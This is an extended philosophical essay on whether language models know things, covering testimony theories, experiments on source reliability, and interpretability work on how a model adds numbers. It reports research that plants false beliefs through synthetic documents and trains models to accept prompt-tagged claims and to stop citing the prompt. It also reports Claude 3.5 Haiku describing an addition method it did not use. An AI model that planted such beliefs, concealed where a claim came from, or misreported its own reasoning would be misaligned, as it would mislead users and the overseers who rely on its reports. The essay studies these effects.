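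Philosophers disagree about how much more a hearer needs. Reductionists, who trace their view back to David Hume, require positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and these reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. Critics reply that people can rarely meet this demand. To check what Alice says, someone may have to ask Bill, and to check Bill they may have to ask Carly. Some reductionists answer that one can at least check particular speakers on particular subjects. If a friend has often told you about getting a new puppy, and you saw the puppy each time, you have a reason to believe the next announcement. A model that learns only from text can't check speakers this way, because it can compare a text only with other texts. Later training that rewards correct answers to sums or working computer code does provide an outside check.

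Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that hearers have a right to believe what they are told unless they have a defeater, such as a reason to doubt the speaker. This makes it easier to explain how small children learn from their parents. Opponents say it permits gullibility, such as believing an anonymous blogger merely because one has no reason not to. Some non-reductionists therefore add that hearers must watch for signs of error. Under this condition, as under the reductionist one, it matters whether a model learns more from good sources than from bad ones.

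### An experiment with tagged sources

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first released in 2023). They used Pythia 2.8B, which has 2.8 billion weights and is tiny by current standards. From a database of about 2.2 million notable people, they took 4,000 of the most popular and prepared six questions about each, such as when the person was born and what they did.

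The researchers replaced the names with meaningless aliases. Some training texts were definitions, each consisting of a tag, an alias and the name it stood for, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags were random strings of six characters, so the model could not have learned anything about them in pretraining. Other training texts paired questions about the aliases with answers. For example, a question about what xyz did had the answer "Queen".

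In the first round of training, 1,000 definitions carried one tag and always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the training text. Another 1,000 carried a second tag and were always wrong. One of these might say that "abc" was Socrates, while the answers about abc described someone who had lived in the UK. The definitions and questions appeared in separate texts, so the model could learn which tag was reliable only by combining information across them.

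The second round contained new people, new aliases and no questions. The model saw 320 new definitions with the reliable tag and 320 with the unreliable one. All the new definitions were correct, so the tags differed only in their past records. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked questions about the new aliases and counted the correct answers.

The model did better on the aliases that came with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant", and found them across 20 runs, each with its own random tags and aliases. The model had learned to predict the text of both sets of definitions about equally well, but it used the reliably tagged ones more when answering questions. The gap was wider when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias.

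One result does not fit the idea that the model had simply learned to trust the reliable source. The second round also included 320 definitions with a third tag, which the model had never seen. When asked for the names behind the aliases, the model did better on these than on the definitions with the reliable tag, even though that tag had a perfect record. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they cannot explain this. When they merged the two rounds into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the model discounted a bad source than that it gave extra credit to a good one.

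A further test varied how often the tags matched the truth. When each tag was right half the time, the tags made no difference. When they matched 95 per cent of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the usually reliable tag more than true definitions with the usually unreliable one. People do something similar when they believe a respected newspaper's error over a tabloid's accurate report.

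*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats the result roughly as an inference about which source to trust, in which the source's reliability is a hypothesis that explains the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer an explanation that needs no such inference. Every training example changes the weights in some direction. After the first round, training on a definition with the reliable tag changed them in a direction more like the one that training on the matching questions would have produced, so learning the definition also improved the answers. They measured this alignment but don't know what causes it. Either explanation would satisfy a reliabilist, since both describe a process that favours better sources. The difference matters on a reasons-based account, because a change to the weights is not obviously a reason.

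### Later tests

The tags were an artificial and very clear signal of reliability. Ordinary documents contain less clear clues, and models do not always respond to them as a careful reader would. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents that supported a false claim. The models often came to treat the claim as true, though the belief was fragile if the claim contradicted basic knowledge about the world. A careful reader might have asked where the documents came from, since nobody who knew about the matter had written them.

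Two experiments from November 2026 show how strongly training can tie a model's answers to a label. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026), researchers trained a model on examples with a cue that pointed to the right answer with a set probability and otherwise to a wrong one, then measured how often the model followed the cue. They conclude that reliable metadata (information attached to a text rather than part of it) can "silently control" a model's behaviour. Such a model may get the right answer from the label rather than from the problem.

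*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports on training models to treat anything inside a certain tag in their instructions as known. When the researchers put false facts inside the tag and had someone argue against them, the original model kept to the false fact in 0.6 per cent of conversations, and the trained models in 47 to 55 per cent. The researchers also converted the models' internal activity into words and counted those related to falsity. On this measure, the trained models scored 0.31 to 0.34 for false statements without the tag and 0.01 or less for those inside it. A reductionist would reject this kind of trust, because the tag had no record of accuracy behind it. The trust also applied to claims in the prompt, not to claims in training text.

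Models have had trouble separating good sources from bad ones in the same prompt. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models one reliable and one unreliable source and told them to ignore the unreliable one when writing a summary. When the reliable source was Reuters, the unreliable one still influenced 43 per cent of summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which are now old models.

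There is also evidence that models retain something like a source's reputation. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) studied models that process images as well as text and found that they encode credibility ratings for news outlets, which affect their judgements. The study covered only eight outlets and compared the models' ratings with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a contested rating service. The models misjudged some of the outlets. A stored opinion of an outlet is useful when a model sees a new article under that outlet's name, but much less so when the model answers from memory and has no record of where the answer came from.

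### Repeating what people have written

Suppose a user asks whether Fermat's Last Theorem is false, and a language model immediately answers "No". The AI researcher Owain Evans argued in 2024 that in such cases the model gives the answer that people gave in relevant texts, favouring texts that resemble those that led to truthful answers in later training. It hasn't weighed the evidence or gone through the proof. If the user asks for a justification, the model may give a good one, but that justification did not cause the first answer.

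A language model draws on many people, unlike a parrot copying one speaker, so Evans does not conclude that models merely parrot people. Combining many judgements can be more accurate than relying on one. For example, the average of many people's forecasts often beats most of the individual forecasters. Combining judgements fails if nearly all the sources share the same mistake.

Evans considers parts of this picture speculative and allows for exceptions. A model may recognise a true statement by something like an expert's intuition. It can do some reasoning internally, such as comparing two people's birth dates to say who was older. It might also weigh evidence during training, if storing many related facts compactly led it to a conclusion that follows from them. Reasoning that a model writes out before answering is more likely to affect its answer, though it does not always. Many current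 models write out such reasoning, so the argument now applies to a smaller share of answers than it did in 2024. It still applies to claims about someone's birthday, because the model usually has nothing from which to work out the date.

Most people who can state Fermat's Last Theorem have not gone through the proof. They rely on mathematicians who have, and hardly anyone denies that they know the theorem is true. So repeating what others have established does not by itself show that a model lacks knowledge.

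Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, nevertheless argues that models reliably pass on information other people have justified but have no reflective justification of their own, which Hila considers necessary for knowledge. Someone without a direct basis for a claim can still meet this standard by consistently evaluating how reliable its sources are, as a person does when they trust mathematicians about Fermat's Last Theorem and ignore cranks. The tag experiment suggests that training can give a model a crude version of this habit, but not a consistent one. In the first round, the model answered questions slightly worse with the false definitions than with no definitions, so it had not learned to ignore the bad source.

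### What gets lost when sources merge

A person who learned a date from an obituary may be able to name the source and then look it up again. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for a comparable record in their model by training a probe on its internal activity as it answered questions about an alias. With the usual word order, the probe could not detect which tag had come with the alias's definition, or even whether there had been a definition. The tag had affected what the model learned but apparently left no trace that the model could use when it answered. A probe can miss such traces, and this one did succeed when the alias came before the tag, so the loss is not inevitable.

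Without a record of sources, it is hard to tell how many witnesses there are. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay about people who publish chatbot output, gives an example. David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got their information from Eve, David has one witness, not two.

A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a birthday is one of two possible dates, and each of three newspapers has a 90 per cent chance of printing the right one. If they investigated independently, the date that most of them print will be right with a probability of

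0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

If two of the newspapers copied the third, all three will agree, but the probability that the date is right is only 0.9. The training text contains three statements of the date whether or not any newspaper copied another. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models settle conflicts in their training text partly by how often each claim appears. Developers often remove duplicate documents before training, but an article that retells another in new words is harder to detect.

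Merging can also hide disagreement. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two detectives who each report that exactly one person stole the curry. One has excellent evidence that it was Steph, and the other has excellent evidence that it was Seth. Someone who hears only their shared conclusion seems justified in believing it. But on the inheritance view, which holds that a hearer's belief rests on the speaker's own evidence, the hearer would have inherited two conflicting bodies of evidence. The example was meant as an objection to that view. It also shows that a model can lose track of a conflict between two texts if it retains the conclusion they share but not the grounds each gave.

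Sometimes a model produces a claim that no author made. Groups of people can do this too. In 2002 the UN Population Commission published a report on global population trends. According to the encyclopedia, different members had studied different regions, so none of them knew the combined result until the report came out. The commission had a procedure for putting the parts together, and it stood behind the report. If a model combines two facts from unrelated authors, the combined claim doesn't transmit any author's knowledge, although it may be perfectly reliable.

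Merging does the most harm to retractions. If the newspaper corrects the botanist's birthday a week later, the correction is a separate text, and other websites may already have copied the wrong date. A careful reader who finds the correction will discard the original and every copy of it, but in pretraining the correction is one more text to predict, alongside the copies. A model can learn something even from a source that is always wrong, so a correction in another document seems unlikely to cancel the original claim reliably. A correction published after training ends cannot affect the weights until developers train the model again, though the model might find it with a search tool.

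People normally judge a source by its track record, its reputation and what it stands to gain. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) points out that a chatbot's answer draws on more sources than the model can name, so readers can't judge those sources this way. They can still check whether the answer fits what they already believe, but someone with a misconception will then accept wrong answers that agree with it and reject right ones that don't.

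### Tracing a claim to training documents

Researchers can recover some of what merging loses. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to large language models. Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if a particular document had slightly more weight in training. Ideally, they would show that the obituary strongly influenced the model's answer about the botanist's birthday.

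The training documents that most influence a model's factual answer do not always state the fact. In 2024 Tyler Chang and colleagues traced the factual answers of a model with eight billion parameters back to its training text. Their method was better than the alternatives at finding documents that affected the model's answers, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding documents that stated the fact. Some influential documents only made a certain kind of answer, or a common name, more likely. As models grew and trained on more text, the influential documents more often stated the fact.

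OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training text of the institute's own models for passages that match parts of an answer word for word. A match shows that the words were in the training text, but not that they caused the model to give that answer.

To treat the model's answer as testimony, one would want a single document that both states the fact and led the model to give it. If the obituary did both, there would be a good case that the answer came from the journalist. If the texts that influenced the answer were mostly about other botanists born in May, it would look more like a guess that happened to match the obituary. Tracing that influence also requires access to the training text, which most companies don't publish, so users of commercial chatbots usually can't do it.

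### From weights to user

Even if the obituary shaped the answer, the user still has to learn the date from the chatbot. The transmission view would require the model to know the date, unless the model is only a channel, like a letter carrier who doesn't need to know what a letter says. But a letter arrives with the sender's words and usually the sender's name, and a model's answer may have neither. Lackey's view allows the model to be ignorant, as Stella was, provided that its statements are reliable.

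Reductionists ask whether the user has reasons to trust the chatbot. Such reasons are easier to get here than they were with training text, because a user can test a chatbot on questions whose answers they have checked independently. But a chatbot's record on capital cities is weak evidence of its accuracy about obscure botanists, so the user needs reasons to trust it on the kind of question being asked.

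Good reasons to trust a model may not be enough to give a user knowledge. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg imagines that Wilma has long known Fred to be reliable. Fred tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. In one version, Fred knows this. In the other, he makes it up, for the first time in his life, and it happens to be true. Wilma has the same evidence in both versions, but she seems to gain knowledge only in the first. A user who gets the botanist's birthday from a usually accurate chatbot is in the same position. Whether the user knows the date depends partly on whether the model recalled it or guessed, and the user can't see which it did.

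The assurance view gives the clearest negative answer, because it requires someone to guarantee the claim. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* makes a similar argument. People who assert something stake some of their reputation on it, and others can question them, compare their accounts and hold mistakes against them. The essay argues that nobody is accountable in this way for text from a model. It is aimed mainly at people who present such text as their own, and it argues that the text would not be their testimony even if models had minds. One could reply that the model simulates an author who makes the assertions, as in make-believe accounts of chatbots, but a simulated author has no reputation to lose outside the simulation.

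People may be able to learn from a chatbot's answer even if it is not testimony. Freiman points out that the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded railway announcements "fake testimony" but accepts that a passenger who discovers the voice is automated still has a good basis for believing the announcement. According to Freiman, the usual refusal to count machines as testifiers assumes that a testifier must have intentions, be open to judgement as rational and responsible, and be someone we can trust in the full sense, which includes the possibility of betrayal. Freiman agrees that chatbots meet none of these conditions and would hold the people and institutions behind them responsible.

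In an earlier paper, *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2024), Freiman also rejects the alternative of treating a chatbot as an instrument, because philosophers analyse instruments in terms of signs and readings, such as the needle on a fuel gauge, while chatbots produce sentences. Freiman proposes a third category, technology-based beliefs, for beliefs people acquire from machines that speak. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) agrees that neither older category covers everything people do with chatbots, but does not base its own classification on the properties of the AI.

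The case for a third category, separate from testimony and instrument readings, is weaker than it looks if it depends on a chatbot's use of language, because a thermometer that announces "It is twenty degrees" is still a thermometer. A better reason is that an instrument measures one thing and its maker can test how well it does so, while a chatbot answers questions on almost anything. A chatbot also doesn't measure facts such as birthdays. It gets them from people who wrote them down, which is why testimony seemed a natural comparison.

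Freiman later defined the third category more precisely and called it "AI-testimony". A person gains knowledge from a chatbot in this way if (1) the output states a claim or allows the person to infer it, (2) an AI generated and delivered the output without another human's direct involvement, (3) the person experiences the output much as they would a human's testimony, and (4) the claim is true. The second condition excludes recorded announcements and text messages from a friend. The third condition is a matter of degree, since a talking robot seems more human than a text message.

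None of these conditions requires the chatbot to be reliable. Taken literally, the definition implies that if the chatbot picks a birthday at random and happens to be right, a user who reads it gains knowledge. Requiring that the chatbot usually get such dates right would exclude the lucky guess. It would also make the resemblance to human speech unnecessary, because sounding human doesn't make a date more likely to be right.

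## How a model came to believe a false baking temperature

Cake recipes usually call for an oven at about 350°F (177°C). A language model that gives this figure from memory learned it from bakers or from people who copied them. Slocum and colleagues replaced this figure with a false one, 450°F (232°C), by training Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on invented documents in which professional bakers use that temperature. They tested whether the model only repeated the new figure or used it as it uses facts it has learned. If a model uses a planted falsehood just as it uses a learned truth, whatever makes the truth count as knowledge must lie outside the model.

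### Planting the claim

The technique, called synthetic document fine-tuning, starts with a several-paragraph description of a world where the false claim is true. In the description for the baking claim, bakers also use frozen butter and add vinegar and boiling water to the batter. Another model then planned, wrote and revised 40,000 documents that fitted the description. Slocum and colleagues mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web documents because a model trained only on the invented ones tended to bring up the claim in unrelated answers.

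The researchers planted 24 false claims this way, usually one per model, and sorted the claims by how strongly each conflicted with what the model had already learned. The cutoff in the table is the date when the model's original training text ends.

| Class | Claims | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Contradicts basic knowledge |
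| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Sounds plausible but contradicts technical knowledge |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Contradicts reports of one event |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 | None |

The cake claim counts as egregious, although it is much less absurd than another egregious claim, that honeybees can break the sound barrier.

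Models typically began to adopt a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. That is a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. It probably helped that the invented documents came last and all supported the same claim. A model could also adopt a false claim by accident. *Layer of Truth* points out that developers who update a model with further pretraining usually filter out toxic and low-quality text but rarely check the text for accuracy.

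### Using and defending the claim

Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for the degree to which a planted claim behaves like genuine knowledge. They measure whether the model uses the claim when nobody has mentioned it (generality), whether it maintains the claim under scrutiny and argument (robustness), and whether it represents the claim internally the way it represents true statements.

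The researchers compared training with two methods that need less computation. In prompting, they put the claim in the model's instructions, using the most effective of 20 prompts. In direct editing, they changed selected weights so that the model would link cake baking to 450°F instead of 350°F.

To test whether models would apply the planted claims beyond direct questions, the researchers gave them tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Trained and prompted models usually relied on the claims, though less so on egregious ones, while directly edited models mostly did not. Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as those trained on more varied documents, but they applied the claim less often in other tasks.

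False claims planted by training withstood challenges better than those planted by prompting. In one test, the researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. When asked about the Kansas vote, the prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected the amendment, but the trained model still answered that it had passed by 52 per cent to 48. In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the planted claim over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, but trained models usually maintained all but the most implausible claims, and some tried to persuade Claude that it was wrong.

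Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before answering, and told it to look for contradictions. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one answer, it noted that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because beyond that the model only repeated itself. They suspect that reasoning training does not reward models for questioning firmly held beliefs, and say that future training might.

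When the researchers pointed out known facts that conflicted with a planted claim, the models often found a vague way to accept both. A detailed account of the truth, presented as a web search result, weakened the belief considerably. But when the search result supported the falsehood, the original model, which had never been trained on the claim, moved towards it by a similar amount. The models seem to have deferred to whatever the search returned, so their corrections are weak evidence that they had recovered the truth.

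A model might also behave this way because it is role-playing someone who believes the claim. To test this, Slocum and colleagues set up situations in which a false answer would cause real harm. A model told to pretend often dropped subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff, while the trained models were more likely to keep them. This is evidence against role-play, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) still lists role-play as a concern for planted beliefs, along with the possibility that a belief appears only in some contexts. One trained model, for example, used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems but recognised the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

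All these models date from 2024 and 2025. Among them, larger models held planted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones, but this may not be true of today's much more capable models.

### What probes could and could not detect

For the internal measure, the researchers trained probes on 200 simple statements unrelated to the planted claims. The probes generally classified the planted falsehood as true and the original fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. But they did the same for prompted models, which often abandoned the same claims under pressure, so passing this test is weak evidence of belief.

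A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, with 20 planted falsehoods and 20 planted truths. The researchers trained probes to separate true from false statements on every subject but one, then tested them on the remaining subject. They included the planted truths so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting that a claim came from invented documents. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

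The probes were linear and searched for a single direction in the model's internal activity, so a more complex method might have found a difference. A detectable difference also does not always mean disbelief. The invented documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text, and the probes appear to have detected this.

Training of this kind can leave other traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues compared models' internal activity before and after training on a narrow topic. The difference indicated the topic even when the models were processing the first few tokens of random, unrelated web pages. With this information, an AI agent identified the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of 33 models, some of them trained on the cake claim. The best agent without it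 did so for 39 per cent. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no such trace.

In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues mixed in ordinary web text, which removed most of the trace. They skipped this step for the model with 40 planted claims to save computation. A planted belief may therefore be easier to recognise than one from pretraining, even if no truth probe can distinguish them.

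### Documents labelled as false

The experiment with tagged sources had suggested that models learn less from sources with a bad record, so Slocum and colleagues tested whether the apparent credibility of the documents mattered. They rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none. The model came to believe the claims about equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Belief depended much more on whether the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another.

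The two experiments are compatible, because the tags had a track record and the invented documents contained nothing that would expose an unreliable expert.

Slocum and colleagues then added a warning to the top of every document that someone had inserted the document to make models believe something false. The warning weakened belief only in egregious claims, even when it also listed which parts were false. Yet when the researchers asked a model whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily recognised that they were not. Either the model did not recognise this during training, or recognising it made little difference. The researchers did prevent belief by training the model on conversations in which it was told to pretend that the claim was true.

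### Making a prompt work like memory

Synthetic document fine-tuning requires a new training run for every set of claims. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes an attempt to avoid this by training models to accept any claim inside a tag. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with the relevant claim in a tag before each document. When they then put new claims in the tag, the original model acted on them 9 per cent of the time on simple questions. This rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

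The resulting beliefs were weaker than those from separate training runs, particularly when a user pushed back. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, most of the effect seems to have come from following the tag. It acted on the claims in about 90 per cent of answers, but in at most 20 per cent without citing the prompt. The researchers also trained models not to mention the prompt, and acknowledge that this may have taught the models to hide the source of a claim without believing it any more deeply.

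The researchers also found that planting a single falsehood can affect what a model accepts about other things. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including "orrenite", a mineral they had made up. The original model gave invented things like this a probability of being real of less than 1 per cent on average. The average was 34 per cent in models that had each been trained on one false claim, and 12 per cent in the model trained to trust the tag. All the models still recognised real things about as well as before.

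### What makes the true temperature knowledge

The model doesn't know that cakes bake at 450°F, because the claim is false. It is less obvious whether a model would know the correct temperature, 350°F, if it had learned the figure only from the same kind of invented documents. That model could use the figure in recipes and defend it in debate, and its internal state might look just like one produced by real recipes.

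A reliabilist judges the model's belief by how it came about. Bakers recommend 350°F because cakes baked at that temperature usually turn out well. If 450°F worked better, bakers would recommend it, and a model trained on their recipes would give that temperature. Invented documents give whatever temperature the researchers choose. In the model with 20 planted truths and 20 planted falsehoods, only half the planted beliefs were true, so even the true ones were right by luck. This difference in origin matters to a reliabilist even if it is invisible inside the model.

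The generality problem arises here too, because the training algorithm treats both kinds of text alike and "learning from text" could describe both processes. The reliabilist can probably distinguish the processes by whether the text depends on how cakes turn out.

The similarity is more troubling on a reasons-based account. Philosophers have long discussed a person whom a demon deceives with false experiences that feel just like ours, so that the person seems to have as much reason for their beliefs as we have for ours. By the same argument, a model trained on forged recipes has as much reason to believe that 450°F is correct as an ordinary model has to believe that 350°F is. One could conclude that both models have good reasons and that the deceived one is merely unlucky.

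The results with warnings suggest that neither the model's planted belief about baking temperature nor its belief in 350°F rests on good reasons. Someone who believed a document for good reasons would normally reconsider on seeing a notice that it was fake, but the models mostly did not. They could also defend planted claims with details from the invented documents, so a model's fluent defence of 350°F is not evidence that it holds that belief for good reasons. But pretraining text is far more varied and includes many conflicting claims, so it may make models more selective than this experiment suggests.

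What a model has already learned partly protects it against adopting false claims. The less probable a claim was under the original model, the less firmly the model believed it after training. This original probability accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most tests. However, Slocum and colleagues planted isolated claims, and a model might adopt a large set of mutually supporting falsehoods more readily.

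The check also works against improbable claims, even when they are true. For events after the cutoff, the researchers had chosen real news that tended to be surprising, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria. The original model often treated the false version, in which the government survived, as more plausible than what had happened.

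## How a model adds 36 and 59, and how it says it does

A model may be able to work out a sum for itself, whereas it can learn the right oven temperature for a cake only from other people's words. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the same Anthropic study that found Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for familiar names, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how the model adds two numbers. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, but its internal activity showed that it had used a different method.

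On a reasons-based account, knowing the sum requires holding the answer for good reasons. Carrying the 1 is a good reason to answer 95, but it seems to have played no part in producing this answer.

### An estimate and a last digit

Haiku's method has two main paths that run in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates another for a sum near 92. The other path uses only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates one for a sum ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

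A rough estimate is enough because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. If S is the true sum and E the estimate, the last digit picks out S whenever

|E − S| < 5.

This is a simplification, since the model also has a path of medium precision and its features have no sharp boundaries.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs such entries because, roughly speaking, a feature adds up a contribution from each number and activates if the total is high enough. Suppose a feature responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 because each makes 5. Together, 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so the feature would also respond to at least one of them, though neither makes 5. The model therefore first recognises particular pairs and then groups those that give the same result.

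Haiku also uses the same entry in text that has no plus sign. In a list of references, the entry helped Haiku predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is the sum of 1959 and 36. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is close to the tacit knowledge that Budding described, in which a single internal state underlies many different performances.

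### How the researchers traced the sum

Single neurons in a language model usually do several unrelated jobs, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model with 30 million features to imitate Haiku's internal activity. For each prompt, they added error terms to make up the difference between the two models. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened others, removed the minor connections, and grouped related features by hand.

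The resulting diagram describes the replacement, so the researchers tested it by changing the activity of Haiku itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the same tens digit as before but the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the features for size disrupted the estimate but did not affect the path for last digits. Other results were less tidy. Without the features for a number ending in 9, Haiku answered 91, although one might expect 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

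These tests are good evidence that both paths contribute to the answer. They are weaker evidence that Haiku doesn't carry, because any correct method of addition would also give 98 for 39 + 59. The main evidence against carrying is the diagram, in which the tens digit comes from the estimate.

The diagram leaves out a lot. Nobody can interpret the error terms, and the method doesn't explain why the model draws on particular earlier tokens at each point, but takes this as given. Even a replacement model that imitates Haiku perfectly might use different mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successful cases.

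In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the process differently. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and they propose that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm, similar to finding the time four hours after nine by moving the hand around a clock. Each point on a helix has a position in a repeating cycle, which can represent the last digit, and a height, which can represent the number's size. The two accounts may therefore describe similar methods, and neither involves carrying a 1.

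Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku misdescribed its method because it learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its explanations imitate those in its training text, in which people describe how people add. The explanation does correctly prove that 36 + 59 is 95. If Haiku usually gets such sums right, a reliabilist could say that it knows the answer but not how it got there.

### What the answer rests on

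What Haiku's answer rests on depends on what it takes for a belief to be based on a reason. Causal theories, the most common kind according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, say that a reason must cause or sustain the belief in the right way. Haiku's answer changes when researchers interfere with its states for "near 92" and "ends in 5", so on these theories it rests on those states, if they count as reasons, and not on carrying.

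The words "in the right way" rule out cases like one from Alvin Plantinga. A man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets flustered, drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but is not evidence for it. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and a model could have one too. If "36" had pushed Haiku towards "95" only because the two numbers appear together in references to *Polymer*, it would have helped to cause the right answer without supporting it.

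Philosophers have proposed several ways to exclude such chains. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes as reasons, which rules out Sylvia's case. But then Haiku's answer would rest on the estimate and the last digit, not on 36 and 59, which come in earlier. John Turri requires the reason to cause the belief in a way that shows one of the believer's cognitive traits, such as a habit of inferring in a certain way. Haiku uses the same table entry in sums and in references, which looks like such a habit. Ru Ye requires the believer to think that the reason supports the conclusion, and the reason must have its effect because of this thought. Nothing in the diagram corresponds to such a thought.

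Counterfactual theories address a puzzle from Keith Lehrer. A lawyer believes a client is innocent of a murder because of a tarot reading. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument and recognises that it proves the client's innocence, but is too horrified by the crime to be convinced by the argument alone. Lehrer thinks the lawyer knows the client is innocent, while Alvin Goldman disagrees. Marshall Swain's theory supports Lehrer's view. Roughly, it holds that a belief also rests on a reason the person has if that reason would have caused the belief in the absence of its actual causes.

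On Swain's theory, Haiku's answer might still be based on carrying if carrying would have produced 95 with the other method switched off. This seems unlikely, because Haiku would first have to add 6 and 9, probably using the same table entry as the other method. Haiku also may not have had the schoolbook calculation in any form before someone asked for an explanation.

Doxastic theories say that a belief rests on a reason if the person believes it to be a good reason. If Haiku's explanation expresses such a belief, its answer rests on carrying from then on, even though carrying didn't cause the answer. The encyclopedia makes this hard to accept with the example of Ezekiel, who believes whatever his cult leader tells him, including that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel's other beliefs don't suddenly rest on his belief in God. Keith Korcz avoids this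 result by requiring the belief about the reason to come from the reason and the conclusion themselves. Haiku's explanation probably fails this requirement too, if it comes from descriptions of how people add.

### Whether computation can be a basis

Titus and Carter, in *What the Tortoise Should Do*, think all these theories miss something. The tortoise in Lewis Carroll's story accepts that p is true and that if p then q, but won't conclude q. Adding the belief that the premises support the conclusion doesn't help, because the tortoise can accept that too and still not conclude q. Causal theories, on the other hand, are too permissive. They allow what Titus and Carter call "widgets", mechanisms that produce suitable beliefs without the person appreciating why the reasons support them.

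They hold that basing a belief on reasons means using what one thinks in aiming to know. They compare this to the gymnast Simone Biles crossing a balance beam. She responds to the feel of the beam and shifts in her weight without needing a separate thought about what balance requires.

The circuit for addition looks like a widget, and Titus and Carter say that one can describe computation completely without mentioning what anything means. But they also distinguish basing from whatever gives rise to it, which they allow might be neurons or computations. So the circuit diagram cannot show that Haiku's answer has no basis, any more than a diagram of a person's neurons could show that the person's answer has none. The open question is whether Haiku aims to know the sum. Developers reward models for correct answers, but it is doubtful that this gives a model an aim of its own.

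Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, argues that beliefs cannot be based on brain processing as such. Sodium ions entering a neuron have no logical relation to a conclusion. People cannot find the relevant neurons by introspection, and they cannot revise a belief by adjusting how the neurons fire. Moore also compares a belief that came from processing alone to one that came from a tarot card or a brain tumour. In Moore's view, the person wouldn't believe it for a reason, even if the cards were always right.

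Moore allows reasons to exist in brain processes, and they could exist in a network too. Multiplying and adding weights is not a reason to answer 95, but "the sum ends in 5" could be a reason that exists in those operations. The conditions about introspection and revision are harder to meet. Moore accepts unconscious reasons only if the person could become aware of them, and when asked about its method, Haiku described a different one. Reasoning that a model writes out meets both conditions better, because the model can take each step as input and correct it.

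### Reasoning before and after the answer

Haiku explained its sum after answering, so the explanation cannot have caused the answer. Owain Evans made the same argument about immediate answers. A chain of thought, the series of steps a model writes before answering, comes early enough that it could cause the answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects how the model reaches its answer.

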